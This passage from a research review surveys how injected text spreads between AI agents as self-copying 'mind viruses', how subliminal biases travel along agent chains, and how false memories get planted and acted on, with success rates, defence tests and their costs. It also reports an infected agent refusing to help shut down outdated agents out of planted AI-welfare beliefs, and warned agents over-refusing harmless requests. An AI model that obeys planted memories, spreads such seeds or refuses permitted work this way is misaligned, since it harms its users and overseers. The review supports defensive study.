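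*Share-Borne AI Virus*, the study of assistants whose users exchange documents, shows the same pattern with newer models. In its 30-agent simulations, each agent infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and the figure fell below 1 as clean agents ran out. An assistant that read an infected document took up the attacker's goal 69 per cent of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76 per cent with Kimi-K2.6, 94 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those rates are at least as high as anything in the table above. What slowed the spread was that clean assistants did not come across infected documents very often. (The attacker's outside service helped to keep these rates up.)

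The spreading was also uneven, which the averages don't show. Of the infected agents, 53 per cent infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of all transmissions. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single document kept infecting readers over 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. For an idea in a document, then, *m* counts everyone who ever opens it, including people's assistants that never dealt with the original carrier. Wiping an infected assistant's memory doesn't help for long while the document is still circulating. The researchers suggest checking the few most widely read documents first. An ordinary classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user also caught every infected memory from their main attack, but it flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones too.

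### What changes along the way

A belief may change as agents retell it in their own words. To measure this, *Mind Viruses* passed ideologies through chains of up to ten hops and kept any agent whose files seemed likely to make it spread something, whether or not the original idea was still there. It then tested for the idea with indirect questions. For example, a user asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents. An agent that had adopted a belief in AI welfare replied that it was the wrong mind to ask, because of what it had read in its files about how minds should treat each other.

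In some chains, the ideology faded while the infection rate stayed high. A message about American dominance became one about how much the agents depended on the Linux system they ran on. A message about AI welfare dropped its position on rights and became a promise between agents to treat each other as real. A chain that started with AI supremacy ended with an agent that described itself as resourceful and direct, had nothing to do, and was thinking of writing some monitoring scripts.

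The researchers give two reasons for this. First, agents were often reluctant to overwrite the default soul file, which tells them to be helpful, so they blended the new idea with it. "Resourceful" and "direct" come from that default text. Second, the message changed as agents retold it, as in the game of telephone, and it tended to become something they accepted more easily. An attacker has to overcome both effects to spread an ideology intact, and many seeds that looked good over two hops lost their ideology over longer chains. The ideas from the coding team did particularly badly. Some never infected a single agent, and those that lasted ten hops left only weak traces of the belief.

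Seeds that asked for exact copying were better preserved, though even these sometimes changed. They are similar to the self-copying injections in *Prompt Infection*. The researchers ran the four action seeds for 20 hops, erasing every file except the soul file after each meeting. All four were still spreading at the end. Two had mostly survived as exact copies, while the cryptocurrency advert and the installation request had accumulated changes. One late version of the advert included permission for agents to rewrite it or drop it. When the researchers tested the surviving versions on fresh agents, some infected more agents than the original did. This was natural selection on a very small scale, since only versions that spread reached the next round.

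The newer models in *Share-Borne AI Virus* often kept the attacker's goal but lost the instruction to spread it, the reverse of what happened in the virus chain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants kept the goal in 98 per cent of cases, but only 71 per cent also kept enough of the instruction to spread it. The two results don't really conflict, because the researchers in the virus chain removed any agent that wouldn't spread something, so the ability to spread was bound to survive among those left. Without that selection, an agent can lose the instruction to spread and keep the goal without passing it on.

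Many of the seeds in *Mind Viruses* shared a strange style, full of resonance, echoes, nodes and the survival of consciousness. Much of this style comes from the models' own associations, because language models asked to write a mind virus used the same themes before any selection for spreading. Llama 3.3 was an exception and hardly used them. Removing the themes made harmful ideologies spread less well on average, but other seeds spread well without them, and a filter that looks for the themes would miss those seeds.

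### What held it back

The researchers varied the circumstances of the clean agents in the chain, and the change that mattered most by far was adding a short warning to the soul file. The warning said that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, that a request to do something and also pass it on is the sign of one, and that the agent should refuse and help to stop the spread. With this warning, the action seeds stopped spreading completely. Warned agents also often persuaded the carrier to drop the idea and clean its own soul file.

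A fixed set of attacks can make any defence look good, so the researchers tried to develop new seeds that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop. Occasionally an agent agreed to carry out the action but refused to pass the seed on. The warning probably works so well because every seed had to include an explicit request to be passed on, and whenever the request was less explicit, agents soon stopped spreading the seed.

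This is better evidence than most defences against injected text have. But it comes from one small model and one method of searching for attacks, and the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attack might persuade a model to ignore its system prompt. The experiment also counted only infections. In the chemistry laboratory simulated by Peigné and colleagues, general instructions to be suspicious made agents refuse many harmless requests. A warning about one specific pattern may cause fewer such refusals, but offices have legitimate messages that say "please do this and tell the others", and someone would have to test how warned agents respond to them.

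Having a task also helped limit the spread, though agents with coding tasks weren't noticeably better at judging the message. When an infected agent next ran, it would return to its half-finished project and not mention the mind virus to anyone. Agents with a blank soul file and no task were the easiest to infect. A strong personality gave no protection against the action seeds. One agent with a pirate persona installed the program and saved the instructions while staying in character.

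Agents became noticeably more distrustful when the researchers told them in the prompt that they were on a social network. The researchers followed up with a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak. They let six agents fill the site with posts, then put an infected post at the top of the page for a clean agent to find. If that agent became infected, they wiped its context, moved the site forward by two hours and observed what it posted.

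Some posts infected their first reader, but nothing that reader then wrote infected another agent, even when the next agent had a blank soul file and the message was harmless. The infected agents had read many other posts, often philosophical ones, and mixed so much of this material into their own versions that little of the request was left. The researchers had some success only when they replaced persuasion with a program that overwrote the soul file of any agent that installed it, which is ordinary malware aimed at AI agents. The program completed one hop about 60 per cent of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5 per cent with GPT-5.4, and it failed with Claude Haiku 4.5.

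The imitation site was an imperfect stand-in because it was small and the agents often recognised names from their earlier visit, which may have made posting again seem pointless. But the goal still failed to spread, even though most of the simplifications probably made spreading easier.

### Looking for one on Moltbook

The researchers then searched 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, dated up to 18 March 2026. They set aside the half that mentioned a token that was the subject of a spam campaign. A keyword search of the rest for attempts to spread something found about 35,000 posts. A language model judged around 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, to be real attempts. The researchers then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

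In the clearest of several apparent epidemics of posts, a message asked agents to post in a particular forum, add the same invitation to all their future posts and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, posted at matching regular intervals and produced most of the activity. A few other agents obeyed the request, but the forum soon went quiet after the seven stopped, so the message had spread at most one step beyond them.

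A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to really spreading. Unconnected agents posted about it, and some continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people elsewhere on the internet, so human owners may have passed some of it between agents. Its installation command replaced an agent's soul file with the religion's teachings, but agents other than the promoter shared that command in fewer than ten posts.

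The researchers found several attempted mind viruses on Moltbook but no successful ones. Their search covered only public posts and was best at finding ideas accompanied by an open request to spread them. It could have missed an idea that spread through paraphrase without any of the keywords, or one that changed agents' private files without affecting their posts. The result is good evidence that crude attempts failed on a large real network in early 2026, when flooding the site with automated posts was easier than getting other agents to spread a message.

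### A bias with no instruction to find

The warning, the keyword search and most filters depend on a message that openly asks for something. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies influence in which the thing being spread never appears in the messages. This influence comes from accidental associations inside a language model. For example, if the system prompt tells Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613, the model becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, and nobody has fully explained why.

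The experiment used a chain of six agents. The first had a system prompt telling it to love a particular number, and a user asked it to share that love. The others had ordinary system prompts, and each talked only to its neighbours. Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times per conversation. They discarded conversations that mentioned the target animal (under 1 per cent), so the agents could not have picked up their preference from reading the animal's name.

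Across ten numbers chosen for their link to lions, the first agent named the lion an average of 427 times as often as the unprompted model did. The effect weakened from each agent to the next, and the sixth named it 3.1 times as often. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often and the sixth 9.4 times as often.

The bias persists over six agents, but it is faint by the last one. These multiples are large because the model rarely named the lion to begin with. The rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a 1,386-fold increase means that the model originally named the lion in fewer than one answer in 1,386. Nine times that is still under 1 per cent. Talking about any favourite number, even one picked at random, also made the agents name lions more often. Compared with random numbers, the chosen ones made the rate about 20 times as high for the first agent and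 twice as high for the last. Across all ten animals tested, the average increase over random numbers at the last agent ranged from none to about double, and it was statistically significant for only three.

Weckbecker and colleagues also tried to make a group of three agents less truthful, and measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared numbers that had made the model more accurate with numbers that had made it less accurate. After the conversation, the first agent's accuracy differed by 1 percentage point between the two sets of numbers, and the third agent's by 0.4 points. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the model scored 78.7 per cent with a neutral prompt and only about 71 to 74 per cent after talking about either kind of number, so the distraction of the conversation lowered accuracy much more than the hidden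 bias did. *Thought Virus* was later retitled to replace "viral misalignment" with "spreading subliminal biases", which suits the evidence better.

The concern is that current defences could miss this method. A filter that searches messages for malicious requests would find only mentions of a number. Rewording each message, which destroys attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, would probably leave the number in. Weckbecker and colleagues therefore argue that the method evades both defences, but their main evidence is that the animal's name was absent, and they did not test the method against working filters. A filter might detect the attack if every agent in an accounting department started to mention 613.

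The method also has practical limits. The researchers controlled the first agent's system prompt, and they only suspect that an outsider could get the same effect through injected text. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Associations also differ between models, so a number linked to lions in one model may not be linked to them in another. Agents running on different models could then all repeat the number while only some of them picked up the bias.

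## A false memory planted in one session and used in later ones

A planted goal can do harm without reaching a second agent if the first agent remembers it. The false bank details in the office's supplier file caused harm this way, weeks after the email arrived. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of delayed attack "sleeper memory poisoning". The paper follows the attack from the document that plants a false memory to the later session in which an assistant acts on it.

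Their tests used single assistants that remember things about one user. The same stages apply in a group, but the agent that reads a memory may not be the one that saved it.

### Saved, retrieved and acted on

For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, a later session has to bring it back, and the assistant then has to act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues describe this with three functions. Let *U* be what the user provides in one session, which is a request *q* and perhaps a document *d*, and let *M* be everything in memory so far. The writing function *W* produces new memories from these, so the memory afterwards is

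*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*),

meaning the old entries plus the new ones. In a later session the user provides something else, *U*′. The retrieval function *R* picks entries that seem relevant, and the language model *G* produces the response

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′)).

The attacker controls only some of the text in *d*. They cannot see or edit the memory, don't know what the user will ask later, and take no part in the later session. The document does not appear in the second formula, so in that session the assistant has only the memory to judge by.

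Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways an agent can write to its memory. It may save something because a text contains an instruction to save it, or because its system prompt includes an instruction to keep whatever seems important. It may save a summary when its context fills up, and some agents turn a job they have just finished into a procedure for next time. Only the first way needs an explicit request to remember something, so a filter that looks for such requests can miss the other three.

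### What the assistants saved

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, computer code, patents and emails. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, such as a liking for a particular brand. In the other 200, it would change what an agent does with its tools, such as where it uploads files. An attack counted as successful only if the saved entry had the intended meaning.

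The researchers compared two arrangements. In one, the assistant saves memories itself with a tool. In the other, a separate language model, called the memory manager, reviews the exchange afterwards and decides what to keep. The table gives the share of tests that ended with the false memory in the store.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs, saved by the assistant | Preferences and beliefs, saved by a manager | Agent actions, saved by the assistant | Agent actions, saved by a manager |
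|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

(The paper's appendix gives 82.2 per cent rather than 96.2 for DeepSeek in the first column, which would put it slightly below the manager's rate.)

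The manager did better mainly because it received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the document, so it could save the false memory only if the reply contained it. The result also depended on which model was the manager. When the researchers tried five managers on a smaller sample, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64 per cent. The table uses Flash-Lite, so a stricter manager would probably have produced lower figures.

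When Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed its own memory and did not save the false preference or belief, it openly refused about 42 per cent of the time, and often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. The other models mostly ignored the instruction without comment. Ignoring it silently protects the user for the moment, but leaves them unaware that the document is dangerous to the next assistant that opens it.

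The results in the table depend on the set-up around each model as well as on the model itself. On a sample of 100 cases, the researchers swapped the whole set-up, including the system prompt, the memory tool and the way documents appear in the context. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 97 per cent of cases with a ChatGPT-style set-up, 3 per cent with a Claude-style one and 1 per cent with a Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 36 per cent in its own set-up to 77 per cent in the ChatGPT-style one. The researchers changed every part of the set-up at once, so the test can't show which part gave the protection.

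Dash and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, inside two agent programs. OpenClaw saved the false content in 34 per cent of tests, and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, saved it in 67 per cent. Of the entries in memory, 17 per cent influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 65 per cent in Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memories automatically. Combining the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes.

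Pulipaka and colleagues had to reconstruct the companies' set-ups, partly from leaked system prompts, so they also tried some attacks on the live websites. These attacks succeeded in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini. They had chosen attacks that already worked against the same model in the laboratory, so the results suggest that the reconstructions were realistic but do not measure how often attacks succeed in general. Claude's 24 out of 25 therefore does not contradict its low rates in the table.

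### What happened in later sessions

The researchers then tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions, without the original document. Half were about preferences and beliefs, tested in conversations of three to six turns, and half were about agent actions, tested with OpenClaw in a simulated workplace. The user's request was related to the false memory in half the sessions of each kind. The researchers gave every model the same 400 memories, whether or not it would have saved them itself, because Claude had saved too few agent instructions for a useful test.

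When a language model chose which memories to retrieve, it included the false one in 90 to 98 per cent of related sessions and 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. A simpler method retrieved false agent instructions at least 98 per cent of the time even for unrelated tasks, partly because it always returns the five most similar entries, however poor the match.

*Hidden in Memory* reports that in related agent tasks, the false memory was retrieved 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Once it was in the context, agents took the attacker's intended action 60 to 89 per cent of the time, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the low end and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the high end. In unrelated tasks, the range was only 6 to 17 per cent. The paper describes its best-known figure, 60 to 89 per cent, inconsistently. The introduction gives it as the rate of retrieval and the abstract as the rate of action, and the detailed results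 support the abstract.

The pattern was the same in conversations, where the false memory affected the answer in 42 per cent of related ones with GPT-5.4 and 85 per cent with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but in no more than 6 per cent of unrelated ones with any model. Pulipaka and colleagues think that a false memory works best when it resembles useful background, such as a preference or a rule about how the user likes things done. Following the memory then does not appear to conflict with helping the user.

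Memories that would make an agent leak data were among the hardest to get saved. Once they were saved, though, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind of memory, from 44 per cent of the time for Claude to 67 per cent for Gemini. This suggests that models are less likely to reject the same content when it comes from their own memory than when it comes from a document. Wu and colleagues found something similar with harmful jobs that were already under way.

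Across all three stages, one fixed attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of related conversations and 3 to 66 per cent of related agent tasks. In unrelated sessions, it never succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time in conversation or 5 per cent in agent tasks. (These figures cover the five models other than DeepSeek, with a language model choosing the memories.)

One model can save fewer false memories than another but act on a larger share of those it retrieves. In related conversations, GPT-5.4 saved 94 per cent of the false memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 72 per cent. But Claude acted on 82.5 per cent of those it retrieved, compared with 45.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, so the whole attack worked more often on Claude (52 per cent against 41). In agent tasks, Claude acted on all three of the false memories it saved, so the attack's overall success rate was low only because Claude saved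 so few of the 100.

### The risk over several sessions

As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant saves a false memory with probability 0.95, retrieves it in a later session with probability 0.8, and then acts on it with probability 0.7. The chance of harm in that later session is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.53.

For five sessions, it is tempting to treat each one as a fresh 0.53 chance, which gives about 0.98 for harm in at least one. That is too high, because the assistant saves the memory only once, and if it doesn't, all five sessions are safe. If it does, each session has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance of harm and a 0.44 chance of passing safely. If the sessions are independent of each other, the chance of harm in at least one is

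0.95 × (1 − 0.44⁵) ≈ 0.93.

With more sessions, the risk approaches 0.95, the chance that the memory is saved, but never exceeds it. Halving that chance lowers the five-session risk to about 0.47, while halving the chance of retrieval lowers it only to about 0.77, because the memory can be retrieved in any of the five sessions.

Real sessions are probably not independent, mainly because retrieval depends on the subject. Suppose the 0.8 means that 80 per cent of users work on the relevant subject in every session and the rest never do. The five-session risk is then about 0.76. If the assistant also reacts to the memory in the same way every time, the five-session risk falls to 0.53, the same as for one session.

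Sessions can also affect each other. A user who notices something odd may delete the false memory, which protects all later sessions. An agent that learns from its own work may instead reinforce it. Dash and colleagues point out that Hermes treats a procedure that ran without an error as confirmed and builds on it, so a false step can become more entrenched each time the agent uses it.

### Checks at the moment of writing

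Because of that ceiling, the natural point for a defence is when the assistant saves a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several defences on assistants that manage their own memory. The figures here are for preferences and beliefs.

A short warning in the system prompt, which told the assistant not to save things just because a document says so, stopped Gemini from saving the false memory and cut Claude's rate of saving it from 64 to 21 per cent. The other four models still saved it about 87 per cent of the time or more. A longer warning, improved automatically over many rounds, cut the rate to about 6 per cent or less for all six models. But when the researchers developed a new attack with this defence in place, the rate rose to 65 per cent for Kimi, 25 per cent for DeepSeek and 15 per cent for GPT-5.5. It stayed below 3 per cent for the other three.

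The researchers also tried marking each document as untrusted. With the marks, GPT-5.5 and Kimi saved fewer than 5 per cent of the false memories in the main tests, though a variation on the attack later succeeded against Kimi up to 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 saved 70 per cent and DeepSeek 79 per cent. Adding the short warning to the marks reduced these rates to 16 and 68 per cent. GPT-5.4 was therefore safest with the long warning and GPT-5.5 with the marks, so a developer who changes models can't assume that the same defence will work. The researchers did not report a test of the long warning and the marks together.

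The warnings did not interfere with ordinary requests. The assistants saved an entry for 839 of 840 direct requests to remember something, and the content was right 95 per cent of the time. But these tests involved no documents, so they don't show whether a warned assistant would still save something from a document when the user wants it to.

Another option is to scan documents before the assistant reads them. The best scanner, the open model Gemma-4-26B, flagged almost every poisoned document and no clean ones. It also located the planted text accurately enough to cut it out at least 95 per cent of the time. These results look better than those for the warnings, but the researchers built the poisoned documents from 20 fixed templates and did not report adapting the attack to the scanner.

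All these defences look for an instruction in a document, but a false memory can also be text that looks harmless when the assistant saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases on ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, and distinguished three kinds of false memory.

The simplest kind is one entry that is plainly harmful, such as a false address for a company's system. The second kind is split over several entries. In the office, one email might mention that a supplier has opened a second account, another might say that the supplier prefers it for large bills, and a third might give the account number. The third kind, such as a note to send an outsider a copy of the month-end report, does nothing until a particular situation comes up. The table shows how often the false memory changed later behaviour in the way the attacker intended.

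| Defence | One harmful entry | Split over several entries | Dormant until triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Weighing sources on retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Three defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checking entries before saving them reduced the overall rate from 62.6 to 20.1 per cent and nearly eliminated attacks that used one harmful entry. It was less effective against the other two kinds because it checks each entry alone, when there may be nothing wrong with it yet. Weighing the reliability of each source at retrieval did little against single-entry attacks, but it worked better than the first method against attacks split across several entries. The combined defence used both methods and a filter for unusual entries.

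Gao and colleagues confirmed the explanation for split attacks by removing entries and rerunning the task. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be how much the answer changes when they remove one entry or the other, and Δ₁₂ how much it changes when they remove both. Their measure of interaction is Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one restores the right answer, so all three changes are 1 and the measure is 1. If the two entries act separately, the measure is 0. The average for split attacks was 0.18, so the harm depended partly on the combination, as in the proof that two safe agents can be unsafe together.

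False memories also did more harm when they came from a tool or another agent than when they came from the user. This is a concern for groups of agents, which get much of their information from tools and each other.

Tools that detect prompt injection have a related weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of attacks that contained an obvious command or pattern, but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like legitimate content, such as a network manual that presents a false login page as standard procedure. Adapting the detectors to memory attacks made little difference. Dash and colleagues recommend stricter rules about what an agent may save and a record of where each entry came from, but did not test either as a new defence.

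### What the checks cost

Most of what an assistant remembers is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can block many harmless messages. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on conversations that contained no attacks. One of them, a language model that checked for suspicious messages before they were saved, blocked 9 out of 2,250 (0.4 per cent) and increased token use by 1.5 per cent. All four together increased it by 4.5 per cent. None made the assistant's answers detectably less accurate, though the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

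A check on retrieved memories raised more false alarms than the check before saving. It dropped only 2.2 per cent of the memories it examined, but each question involved several memories, so 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. An auditor examined 50 of the dropped memories and found a good reason for dropping only two. The false alarms arose partly because the check examined a short note without the conversation it came from, whereas a check before saving examines the whole message. Retrieval also happens repeatedly, so the same harmless memory can be dropped many times.

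Bhowmik found no downside to checking the origin of messages, but this result means little. The conversations had no record of origin, and the software treated every message as coming from the user, so the check had nothing to block.

### Recommendations planted by real companies

Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were already trying to plant memories in AI assistants, a practice they called "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, they looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts for doing this. The prompts came from 31 companies in industries including finance, health and law, and one of the companies sold security products.

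The companies hid the prompts behind helpful-looking buttons, typically labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools generate these buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a website into the memory of AI assistants.

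Unlike in *Hidden in Memory*, the request to remember arrives here as the user's own message. A warning to distrust documents doesn't cover it, and neither does a rule that only the user may add memories. A record of where each memory came from would help only if it showed that a link had supplied the message's text.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The report's examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical. Still, the companies had chosen to plant memories promoting a product or brand, which had the highest average success rate of the five types of false memory in laboratory conversations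 run by Pulipaka and colleagues. Once such a memory was in the context, the rate was 41.5 per cent across related and unrelated sessions.

Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. That should work for obviously strange memories, but a note that some website is a good source on health is harder to catch, because the user might well have saved it on purpose. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test how well users catch false memories when they review what their assistant has stored.

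## How the design of a memory decides whether poison lasts and spreads

The design of an assistant's memory partly determines what happens to a false note after the assistant saves it. One system may keep the note word for word and return it in every later session, while another may reduce it to a short fact or never return it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave five memory systems the same tasks, poisoned each once, and tracked what the agent did in later sessions.

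### Five ways to remember a session

All five are open-source systems that developers can attach to an agent, and in the tests they followed the same cycle. Before each session, the system searched its memory for material related to the user's request and added the results to the agent's context. Afterward, it received a record of the session, including everything the tools had returned. Each system stored this record differently.

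| System | What it stores | What it returns to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note on each session, with links to related notes | Five notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | The session's text, and a graph of the people, things and relations in it | Ten facts from the graph |
| Letta | A small core memory, past conversations and an archive | The whole core, and five results from each of the other two |
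| Mem0 | Short facts that a language model extracts | Twenty facts |
| Memora | Facts and search cues, with links to the sessions they came from | Ten facts, and the text of linked sessions |

A malicious line in a tool result is part of the session record, so it reaches all five systems. A-MEM keeps much of the session's text, often including the malicious line. Mem0's language model may leave the line out when it extracts facts. Graphiti stores the full text, but its search returns only facts from the graph, so the line can stay in memory without ever reaching the agent. In Memora, a search that finds only a harmless fact can still return the poisoned session linked to it.

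Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long. Of these, 93 stayed within one of four domains (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) and 31 mixed all four. The other 31 also mixed all four but started with about 48 old conversations already in memory. In each run, the researchers added malicious text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The text asked for one specific action, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. Later requests and tool results contained nothing malicious, so the text could influence later sessions only through memory.

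### The original entry and its copies

Suppose an agent pays a firm's bills. On Monday it reads an email with false bank details for a paper supplier and saves them as entry A. On Thursday the supplier's invoice arrives, so the agent retrieves A and pays into the wrong account. The memory system then stores entry B, which records that the agent paid the supplier at that account without any problems.

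Yang and colleagues call it *persistence* when a later session retrieves an original poisoned entry, and *propagation* when it retrieves a poisoned entry from a later write. Thursday's session shows persistence. If the session for the next invoice retrieves only B, it shows propagation, and if it retrieves both entries, it shows both. Propagation also covers harmless old entries that the system rewrites to include the poison, which A-MEM can do when it updates linked notes.

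Entry B may do more harm than A because it looks like evidence that the account is the right one. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that several poisoned entries can make an instruction look like established practice. They kept retrieved memories out of the session records so that the systems could not copy old entries directly into new ones. Poison could get into a new entry only through what the agent wrote or did, or through the memory system's rewriting.

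### What came back, and what the agent did with it

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks within one domain. The last column gives the share of poisoned retrievals that included at least one later copy, with or without the original.

| System | Runs where it saved the poison | Later tasks where it returned the poison | Later tasks where the agent took the attacker's action | Runs with at least one such action | Poisoned retrievals that included a copy |
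|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 18% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 38% |

Four of the systems almost always saved the poison, but they differed widely in how often they returned it. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the malicious text exactly but left it out of the facts it returned. When any of these four returned the poison, the agent took the attacker's action 23 or 24 per cent of the time, so their designs mattered mainly by changing how often the poison came back. With Mem0, the agent took the attacker's action in only 14 per cent of the tasks where the poison was returned.

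With Letta, the harm was unusually concentrated in a small share of runs. The agent took the attacker's action in only 17 per cent of runs but in 15 per cent of all later tasks, so it must have taken it repeatedly in the affected runs, unless those runs were the longest. Letta's core memory is always in the agent's context, so poison that gets into it is present for every task, which would explain the repetition.

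The researchers also tried malicious texts adapted to each system. These raised the share of later tasks that included the attacker's action from 15 to 46 per cent for Letta and from 21 to 44 for A-MEM, but only from 8 to 9 for Graphiti, which still returned the poison less than a third of the time. A developer who tested only the ordinary texts would have ranked Letta in the middle of the group and missed that it was the most vulnerable to adapted ones.

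Three other models received the same adapted texts, and each also did the least harm with Graphiti, though the order of the other systems changed. This is the study's best evidence that the memory's design matters in its own right. It doesn't show that graphs make a memory safer, because the systems also differ in how much they return and how they search.

### Longer jobs and fuller memories

When the tasks came from all four domains, the poison mostly affected the domain the attacker had targeted. The agent took the attacker's action in 11 to 38 per cent of later tasks in that domain. In other domains, it did so in 3 to 6 per cent of tasks with four of the systems and never with Graphiti. Judging by these rates, the runs seem to have used the adapted texts. A-MEM still returned the poison in 66 per cent of tasks from other domains, but the agent acted on it in only 5 per cent of those. Pulipaka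 and colleagues also found that false memories rarely affect unrelated requests.

The effect weakened over time for every system except Letta. With Letta, the agent took the attacker's action in about 15 per cent of tasks soon after the poisoning and still did so more than 30 sessions later.

When Letta's memory already held old conversations, it returned the poison in 8 per cent of later tasks, down from 56 per cent, and the agent never took the attacker's action. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories affected what Letta moved into its core memory. In a separate test within single domains, placing the poison halfway through the run instead of at the start cut Letta's rate of harmful tasks from 46 to 7 per cent, while Mem0's rose from 21 to 25 per cent.

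A well-filled memory gave much less protection with Memora. The agent took the attacker's action in only 5 per cent of later tasks, but runs averaged about 21 later tasks, and 45 per cent of runs included at least one such action. The 45 per cent figure matters more to an operator whose agent handles payments.

Memory systems that return less poison may also be worse at recalling old conversations. At the end of the runs that began with such conversations, the researchers asked the agent a question about them. Agents with A-MEM and Memora, the two systems that returned poison most often, answered correctly 77 and 75 per cent of the time, against 64 to 70 per cent for agents with the other systems. There were only 31 different questions, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. Agents with Graphiti, which returned poison less often than those two, completed more of their ordinary tasks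 than agents with any other system, so a memory that returns less poison need not make an agent worse at its job.

### Why poison gets in so easily

Dash and colleagues compared the agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes and traced memory poisoning to nine weaknesses. Two are in the language model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the system prompt. Its rules on what to save are often vague, and its instructions for compacting a long session rarely tell the model to treat outside text differently from the user's words.

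The other five are in the program around the model. Usually the program saves whatever entry the model chooses without checking it, and nobody inspects the procedures an agent writes for itself. If a procedure contains a false step, the agent can build on that step when it improves the procedure. Text from every source goes into one context, and an outsider can influence when the program compacts that context by supplying long enough content.

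Better models alone would not fix most of this. Running the same model, OpenClaw saved 8 per cent of false statements that looked like useful facts and contained no instruction, while Hermes saved 64.5 per cent. Hermes also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, much as Letta supplies its core and the agents in *Mind Viruses* load their soul files. In OpenClaw, the agent must call a search tool to see anything from memory.

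PromptArmor did best of the four injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tested. DataFilter flagged 53 per cent of harmless inputs but only 23 per cent of poisoned ones, so an input it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one it let through. CommandSans caught 52 per cent of poisoned inputs but also flagged 45 per cent of harmless ones. PIGuard almost never raised a false alarm but missed 62 per cent of attacks. After retraining on memory attacks, it caught 47 per cent of the attacks that looked like legitimate content, up from 18 per cent, though its false alarm rate rose from 0.3 to 5.3 per cent.

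Since these tools examine only incoming text, Dash and colleagues argue for a check that compares each proposed entry with what the agent is allowed to store and do. For the bill-paying agent, the check could allow bank details into memory only if they come from the firm's own list of suppliers.

### When several agents use one memory

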